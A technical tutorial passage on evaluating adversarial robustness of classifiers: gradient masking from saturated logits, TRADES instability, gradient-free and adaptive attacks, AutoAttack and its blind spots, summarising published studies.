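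Mistakes of this sort are much easier to catch than a weak search because anyone can measure the resulting image. The corrected audit saves its adversarial examples to disk, and a separate program compares them with the original images and runs the unmodified defense on them.

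## Training losses that flatten or rescale the outputs

The training loss can cause a network to mask its gradients even if every operation in the network is differentiable and the training attack takes many steps. If the loss makes the outputs very large, the attacker's gradient vanishes. Penalties that push outputs together can leave a loss surface full of small bumps. An attacker can often restore a vanished gradient by changing the attack's loss, but a bumpy surface is harder to overcome.

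### Why confident outputs stall an attack

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into the probabilities p that enter the cross-entropy loss ℓ:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

ℓ = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of ℓ with respect to a logit is pᵢ for a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the correct class y. In other words, it is the softmax output minus the label, if the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

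∇ₓ ℓ = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's logit, multiplied by the wrong class's probability. As the correct class's logit lead grows, these probabilities shrink exponentially, and the gradient shrinks with them.

Suppose the logits are (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by 10 or 100 never changes which class has the largest logit, so all the adversarial examples remain. The table shows how the gradient with respect to the logits changes, computed exactly and in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use.

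| Multiplier | Logits | Exact gradient | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) |
| 10 | (30, 10, 0) | (−2 × 10⁻⁹, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴) | (0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| 100 | (300, 100, 0) | (−1 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷, 5 × 10⁻¹³¹) | (0, 0, 0) |

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it, but rounding can misdirect or stop it. With a multiplier of 10, the correct class's probability is 0.999999998, which rounds to 1, so subtracting the label leaves exactly zero. The gradient still pushes the wrong classes' logits up but no longer pushes the correct class's logit down, so PGD may move in the wrong direction. With a multiplier of 100, the wrong classes' probabilities are far below 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, the smallest positive number that the format can store, so they round to zero too and PGD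 doesn't move.

An early defense called defensive distillation produced outputs of this kind. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how the designer trains a second network on the first network's predicted probabilities, dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax when training both networks. With T = 100, the second network needs logits 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities. These large logits remain when the designer removes the temperature after training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Carlini and Wagner got around the defense by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient.

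Gradients can vanish even in models trained without a defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell marked bubbles on ballots from blank ones. For one network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 bubble images they tested. In one example they worked through, a mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computation returned zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

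The same network kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. An attack on the difference between the two logits reduced accuracy to 0%. With only two classes, the gradients of these two losses have the same signs, so both attacks would take the same steps in exact arithmetic, and the whole difference comes from rounding. At 8/255, the network kept 100% accuracy under both attacks, so the masking made no measurable difference. Masking did make a difference for a network of the same design trained on a harder dataset, which kept 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the logit-difference attack.

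### Margin-based and scale-free losses

The margin loss compares logits without the softmax. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the leading wrong class and −1 for the correct class, however confident the network is. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the input gradient 100 times as large but doesn't change its signs, so PGD takes the same steps.

A very extreme rescaling could still push the numbers out of range, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

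DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For (3, 1, 0), the ratio is −2/3, and multiplying the logits by 10 or 100 doesn't change it. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either, so the loss depends only on what affects the classifier's decision. The loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator for their ballots.

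The loss used in an attack can greatly affect the measured accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues that classifies 81.3% of unmodified images correctly. An attack on the cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, and one on a version of DLR that aims at particular wrong classes left 41.2%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, so they had evidently used a better attack than the cross-entropy one. Dividing the logits by a constant was also enough to make the cross-entropy attack far more effective. Across 49 networks, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy as much as 89 points higher than the best attack did, while the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best.

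Another option is to keep the cross-entropy and fix the scale. The method in Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiplies the logits by a constant c, which it recalculates before each step. While the classifier is still right, it picks the c that maximizes

c · (1 − p₍₁₎)

where p₍₁₎ is the top class's probability after scaling. This quantity is the weight on the direction that raises the runner-up relative to the top class, and making it large keeps it well above the rounding error. If c is too large, 1 − p₍₁₎ vanishes, and if c is too small, the product is small anyway. For (3, 1, 0), the best value is about 0.62. An older and simpler rule divides the logits by the gap between the top two, which gives c = 0.5 and a weight only 3% smaller. That may be why the new rule never improved on the old one by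 more than 0.2 points on 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

Yu and colleagues attribute the weakness of cross-entropy attacks to numerical error. This explanation fits the network from Atzmon and colleagues, on which Yu and colleagues' method cut measured accuracy from 79.1% to 40.1%. It is less convincing for ordinary adversarially trained networks, because few of their predictions are likely to be confident enough to cause serious rounding error. On those networks, the method typically lowered measured accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

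Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the attack gives each wrong class. With logits of (0.3, 0.1, 0), the two wrong classes get nearly equal weights of 0.32 and 0.29. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes these weights to 0.114 and 0.042, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the higher logit. This addresses the flaw in the objective that Robey and colleagues described, in which the attack raises the loss without changing the predicted class.

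### Outputs on the wrong scale

Text classifiers can have the same problem, even though attacks on them change words or characters instead of pixels. Many of these attacks compare how candidate changes affect the predicted probability. If that probability is very close to 1, every candidate appears to have no effect.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* demonstrates this on a classifier of film reviews. The attacker recalibrated a copy of the classifier by dividing its logits by a temperature chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on ordinary reviews. The attacker then ran the attack on the copy and tested the resulting texts on the original classifier. The table shows accuracy under one word-replacement attack.

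| Classifier | Direct attack | Attack through a recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4% | not tested |
| The same classifier with its logits scaled up | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training with normalized gradients | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Scaling up the logits nearly tripled the measured accuracy under attack without changing any predictions. Danskin's Descent Direction, a training method that Latorre and colleagues designed to find better weight updates, also appeared to triple it, but mostly because one step normalizes gradients and makes the classifier overconfident. This removes most of the method's apparent benefit for text, though it is only weak evidence about its results on images.

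Underconfidence also interferes with the attack's search, though less. When the logits were scaled down until the classifier was barely more than 50% sure of any answer, accuracy under a character-level attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%. Recalibration hardly helped the attack, but tuning the temperature directly to make the attack as effective as possible brought accuracy down to 22.0%.

Training at a high temperature did seem to provide some real robustness. With a training temperature of 200 and no distillation, accuracy under the word-replacement attack rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, even after recalibration. Nobody has fully explained this gain, but larger logits alone can't account for it, because recalibration would have cancelled their effect.

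Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) distorts the outputs less directly. It counts the PGD steps needed to fool the network on each training image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, GAIRAT appeared to beat standard adversarial training, with 53.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD compared with 46.7%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 inside the attack, which lowered GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.9%. The same change weakened the attack on the standard network, raising its accuracy to 52.6%. Under the strongest attack on each network, which used more steps and restarts, GAIRAT's accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 46.1% for the standard network.

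Hitaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that scaling restored a vanished gradient. But multiplying the logits pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which would make vanishing worse. A more likely explanation is that GAIRAT's logits are too close together, as in the (0.3, 0.1, 0) example, and that scaling them up directs the attack toward the strongest wrong class. This would also explain why a 200-step attack with very small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, since more steps don't fix a poor objective.

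### Logit pairing and its audits

Other training losses act on the logits directly. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps a network's logits f similar for an image x and its adversarial version x̃:

adversarial training loss + λ ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* also reports results for two penalties that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

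On ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, adversarial logit pairing reached 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, which are designed to produce a particular wrong class. PGD training without the penalty reached 3.9%. However, the attacks took at most ten steps and moved each pixel by at most 2 levels per step, so they could move a pixel by at most 20 levels in total, while its allowed range spans 32.

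*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The test therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure, but that figure came from a ten-step attack, which isn't strong evidence of robustness.

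The released networks' loss surfaces were often bumpier than an undefended network's, with lower loss close to the original image. Attacks on them took more steps but worked just as well. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that the training differed from the min-max objective because its inner search moved images toward a particular wrong class instead of maximizing the loss, and because part of the training loss came from unmodified images.

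Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three penalties on networks they trained themselves. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the short attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the long one took 200 steps of about 0.2 from up to 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the short attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the long one took 400 steps of 4/255 from up to 100 starting points. In "mixed" adversarial training, half the training images are adversarial.

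| Dataset and training | Short attack, one start | Long attack, one start | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, mixed adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| MNIST, mixed with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
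| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed adversarial training | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed with adversarial logit pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The loss surfaces had many local maxima, and for some images only a small share of the 10,000 starting points led to a successful attack. The gradient-free SPSA attack also performed poorly on these surfaces. With a single starting point, it left the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy, about 49 points above the lowest accuracy in the table.

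Adversarial logit pairing kept an advantage of 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, though with 1,000 images the MNIST difference could easily be due to chance. When all the training images were adversarial, adding the logit pairing penalty slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the remaining gains are real, since the penalty also distorts the loss surface.

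### TRADES

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has a penalty much like adversarial logit pairing. It minimizes the ordinary loss on unmodified images plus a term for the largest change that an attack can make to the network's prediction:

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The inner search moves the prediction away from the network's own output for the original image, whether or not that output is correct.

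In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that identical settings could produce either a normal network or a masked one, depending on the random seed. They counted a network as masked if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The table shows how many runs produced masked networks on CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1.

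| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, none of ten runs failed at a learning rate of 0.01, while all ten failed at 0.05. The number of classes also seems to matter. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, masking occurred in none of six runs on CIFAR-10 but in all three on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

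These runs kept the learning rate constant, which probably exaggerates the risk in practice. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as most researchers do, all three runs at β = 1 still failed, but none of the six runs at β = 3 or β = 6 did.

Masked networks averaged 27.6% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 24.4% for normal ones, but 12.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.1%. A researcher who picks the best seed or epoch by PGD-10 will therefore tend to pick a masked network. Changing the attack's loss doesn't fully expose the masking. On one masked network, accuracy was about 19% under each of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, including the one that uses DLR, but 12.2% under Square Attack.

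To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which checks whether an attack has converged:

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₖ − x) · g

Here xₖ is the input where the attack stopped and g is the loss gradient there. FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if it were linear from that point. For the two-pixel classifier with a budget of 0.1, FOSC is 0.24 at the original image and 0 at the corner where PGD ends. A high value suggests that the attack could have raised the loss further. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient is exactly zero, so it would not detect the masking in the ballot classifiers.

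In one masked run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. Gradients at different steps of the same attack also began to point in different directions. In some later epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than unmodified ones. Catastrophic overfitting has the same symptom, but it is usually associated with single-step attacks, and the inner search in this run took ten steps.

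The KL term seems to cause the overestimation. Its contribution to the weight gradient spiked when the overestimation began, while the ordinary loss's contribution stayed steady. When Li and colleagues replaced the inner search with PGD against the correct label, the overestimation disappeared and AutoAttack accuracy was about normal, at 20.0%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell to 50.3%, compared with 53.4% for normal TRADES networks. Another attempted remedy, training the network to tolerate small changes in its weights, made masking more common, and it occurred in all 20 runs at β = 1 and 3.

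Some masked runs recovered without intervention. In one, FOSC dropped to nearly zero in the same epoch as a small dip in training accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to a difficult batch that caused an unusually large weight update. Their repair imitates this by adding random noise to the training images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC on the validation images exceeds a threshold. They also exclude checkpoints with a high FOSC from selection.

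With the repair, the seeds that had produced masked networks averaged 24.5% under PGD-10 and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as normal networks. Stricter checkpoint selection may account for part of this improvement. The noise probably also helped, since FOSC returned to normal after the noisy batches in the run that Li and colleagues plotted.

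## Tests that show whether the search failed

High robust accuracy can mean that the network is robust or that the attack was weak, so an evaluator needs separate evidence about the attack. The evaluator can check whether attacks rank in the expected order of strength, search without the network's gradients, examine the path the attack took, or design a new attack for the specific defense. These tests can expose a failed search, but passing them doesn't prove that the search succeeded.

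### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients. Each comes from a comparison whose outcome should be clear in advance.

An attack with an unlimited budget should fool the classifier on every image. The attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so an adversarial example always exists, and any remaining accuracy means the attack failed to find one. The ballot classifier that kept 100% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack at 255/255 is an extreme case of this failure. Results are also suspicious if a much larger budget hardly helps the attack. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an exact search could never do worse with the larger budget and should usually do much better.

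White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, since an attacker with the model's weights has more options. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its original evaluation, where transferred adversarial examples reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did.

PGD's many small steps should work better than FGSM's one large step. If FGSM beats PGD, either PGD got stuck at a poor local maximum or its settings are wrong, such as ten steps of 0.5/255, which can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. PGD should also beat random sampling, which is a very inefficient way to find adversarial examples. If 100,000 random points around an image include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD searched badly.

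Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case of masking, but later papers began to treat their absence as evidence that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns the amount during adversarial training. Its designers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained new networks with it on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with PGD-10, first using one gradient per step and then the average of 25. The table shows results at a budget of 4/255 for three of their five versions.

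| Network | No attack | PGD-10, one gradient per step | PGD-10, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| Noise in the weights, one scale per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise in the weights, one scale per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| Noise in the internal signals, one scale per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |

Across all five versions, the noise appeared to add 4 to 12 points of robust accuracy but actually removed 3 to 8. The five checks detect attacks that finish in the wrong order or fail outright. Here the noise weakened PGD by 12 to 18 points, enough to make a harmful change look useful but apparently not enough to reverse the order of the attacks. Popovic and colleagues took the result of the five checks from the designers' paper, so the counterexample holds only if the new networks would have passed them too.

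### More steps and better step sizes

The simplest response to a doubtful result is to run the attack for more steps. One defense trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its designers tested it with ten PGD steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports that the defense's accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with 100.

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, often well below the highest value the attack could reach. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget, which lets it explore the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best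 point found so far. When all the attacks maximized the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six hand-tuned versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

Longer runs don't help much if the gradients point the wrong way. The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defense keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss jumps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD on it for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

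### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) to minimize the margin f, here the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. At each step, the attack draws n random patterns v, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. It evaluates the network a short distance δ along each pattern and the same distance in the opposite direction, and combines the differences:

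g = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

The attack then moves the image against g, returns it to the allowed set, and repeats.

The rounding defense for the two-pixel classifier shows why this can work when the gradient is useless. At (0.6, 0.5), the rounded score has a slope of zero. With δ = 0.06 and v = (+1, +1), the two nearby inputs round to (0.7, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), which score 0.6 and 0.2. With v = (+1, −1), they round to (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6), which score 1.0 and −0.2. Averaging the two estimates gives g ≈ (6.7, −3.3), so the attack correctly darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With δ = 0.01, all four inputs would round back to (0.6, 0.5) and the estimate would be zero.

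JPEG compression also rounds values. The JPEG defense was originally tested on adversarial examples computed against the classifier alone and then compressed. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet with a budget of 2 brightness levels, the defended classifier kept 15% accuracy and the undefended one 0%. The defended classifier's accuracy also fell to 0% when they used SPSA to attack the compression and the classifier together.

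SPSA requires a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps, or up to 819,200 for a single image. With less computation, the attack can fail even against a network that has no defense. An ordinary ImageNet classifier kept 29% accuracy under SPSA with 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. Before citing a failed SPSA attack as evidence of robustness, an evaluator should show that the same settings break an undefended network.

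Gradient-free checks are still part of good practice. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples, resist attacks better than ordinarily trained neural networks. They supplement AutoAttack with SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to check for gradient masking. This check is particularly relevant to kernel machines because some common similarity functions become almost flat far from the training examples, which could weaken a gradient attack.

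### Why transfer attacks can miss everything

A transfer attack also avoids the defended network's gradients, but it searches on a substitute network. Even an unlimited search would only find the worst input for the substitute, which the defended network may classify correctly.

The high-level guided denoiser, which won the 2017 competition, shows how completely this can fail. Its designers described their test as white-box, although they had computed the adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues measured 75% accuracy under this attack, almost as high as on unmodified photographs. They then brought accuracy down to 0% using PGD through both networks, and didn't need SPSA because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network.

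A transfer attack can fail even when its source network has the same architecture as the target. The k-WTA paper attacked its defense from an independently trained copy of the same network and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in their internal representations when trained from different random weights. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, which is too rarely to disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. Transfer works well when the evaluator can build a substitute that computes nearly the same function as the target but is easier to search.

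### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two use Auto-PGD, one to maximize the cross-entropy and the other to maximize the DLR loss for each of nine wrong classes in turn. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead makes random changes, keeping those that help.

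Researchers who propose a defense normally choose the loss, step size and number of steps used to evaluate it, and a poor choice makes the defense look better. Croce and Hein removed these choices by running a fixed suite with the same settings on every network. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks, and were within 0.03 points of the reported figure for the other.

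Using several kinds of attack also mattered, because each can fail badly on its own. The table shows results for four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255: the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a k-WTA network, and one network each from Pang and colleagues and Chan and colleagues.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
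|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| k-WTA | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

FAB found no adversarial examples for the k-WTA network, and the cross-entropy attack missed almost all adversarial examples for the network by Pang and colleagues. On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within half a point of each other and the gradient-free attack was weaker, as expected when gradients are informative.

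AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers that covered more than 120 models by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. RobustBench also flags a model when Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do, which is an automatic check for one of the five warning signs.

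Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. The k-WTA results support their caution. AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, which was enough to refute the reported figure, but an attack designed for k-WTA lowered a similar network's accuracy to 0.16%.

### Inspecting the search itself

An attack's intermediate steps can reveal a fault that the final accuracy does not show. Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators of such faults that a program can compute from an attack's run, and suggested a fix for each.

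| What triggers the indicator | Suggested repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average over the randomness or over nearby images |
| The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless input | Return the best input found |
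| The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The result fools the substitute network but not the real one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries makes a simple programming error by discarding successful adversarial examples. This error matters most when the loss is jagged. On the k-WTA network, PGD found adversarial examples for 23% of the test images and then moved away from them.

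Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The evaluations of six were already known to be wrong, and the seventh defense was a detector of adversarial examples. At least one indicator triggered on every defense. Accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and at most 9% under the repaired attacks. No indicator triggered on an adversarially trained network with 48% robust accuracy.

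The indicators also exposed a weakness in the DLR loss. One of the defenses gives nearly equal scores to every class when an image looks unlike the training data. The DLR loss then divides by a number close to zero. Auto-PGD reduced this defense's accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy.

Since Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defenses for their known faults, the experiment doesn't measure how often the tests would miss a network with masked gradients. They compare the method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. A program can also detect that an attack ignores part of the defense or that optimizing its loss doesn't lead to adversarial examples, but a person still has to design a better attack or loss.

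### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies how a defense works and designs the attack for it. Few designers tried this on their own defenses in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had withstood some adaptive attack by their designers. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed, using only well-known techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

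The attack on k-WTA averaged the gradients at 20,000 random points near the image before each step, because each gradient was thought to be valid only in a tiny region. Averaging smooths out the jumps between these regions. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Ordinary PGD training typically keeps more than 40%, so adding k-WTA had removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding had also reduced that benefit, but by less.

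In other cases the designers had optimized the wrong quantity. *The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change in an unusual way. PGD makes a network abnormally confident in its wrong answer, while attacks that minimize the change to the image stop so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the answer. The detector could recognize both patterns, and its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255.

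Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image x′ whose scores matched those of an ordinary image x* from another class:

minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

Here z is the list of class scores. These adversarial examples had ordinary confidence, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected a small share of normal images.

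A less obvious error affected the evaluation of a defense that trains a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising every score equally, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all the others, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. Since the defense was also simple and its gradients looked informative, they judged 37% to be close to its true robustness.

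Unusual results in the original paper sometimes pointed to the mistake. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and 32% with the margin loss, a much larger gap than usual. Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code and found that the code used the raw gradient instead of its sign, so PGD barely changed the input when the network was confident.

Language-model defenses have had the same problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites 2025 work in which a better attack objective raised the attack success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

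### A defense that passes AutoAttack

Any standard test becomes a fixed attack, which can fail to find adversarial examples even when the network isn't robust. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a defense that exposes this weakness in AutoAttack. They placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial examples, a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The denoiser hardly changes the image and is fully differentiable. It also has a direct connection from its input to its output, which normally helps gradients pass through.

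The denoiser masked the classifier's gradients almost completely. Square Attack still broke the combination easily, so Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three networks and used one of the three, chosen at random, for each evaluation. The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10 networks of one design, at a budget of 8/255. The bypass attack computes its gradients on the classifiers without the denoiser.

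| System | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One classifier with a denoiser | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random choice of three, each with a denoiser | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Square Attack would defeat the denoiser alone, but the random choice of classifier interferes with it. The attack keeps or rejects each change by comparing the loss before and after, and this comparison is unreliable if the two evaluations use different networks. PGD would defeat the random choice alone, because the three classifiers are similar enough that one adversarial example fools them all, but the denoiser stops it.

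Boytsov and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses, which averages gradients over several draws, and added Square Attack. Their best ensemble of ordinarily trained classifiers reached 74% accuracy under these attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.1% for the top model on RobustBench at the time. The bypass attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 5%, and it reduced the best ImageNet ensemble's accuracy from 63% to 0%.

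The highest score came from an ensemble of classifiers that were adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255 before Boytsov and colleagues added the denoisers. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% on adversarial examples transferred from the classifiers without the denoisers. AutoAttack therefore overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 72 points. The remaining 18.2% probably reflects some real robustness from the adversarial training.

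Randomness alone doesn't explain AutoAttack's failure. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ensembles of three different architectures without denoisers. These ensembles kept 29% to 47% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below their members' average accuracy under PGD.

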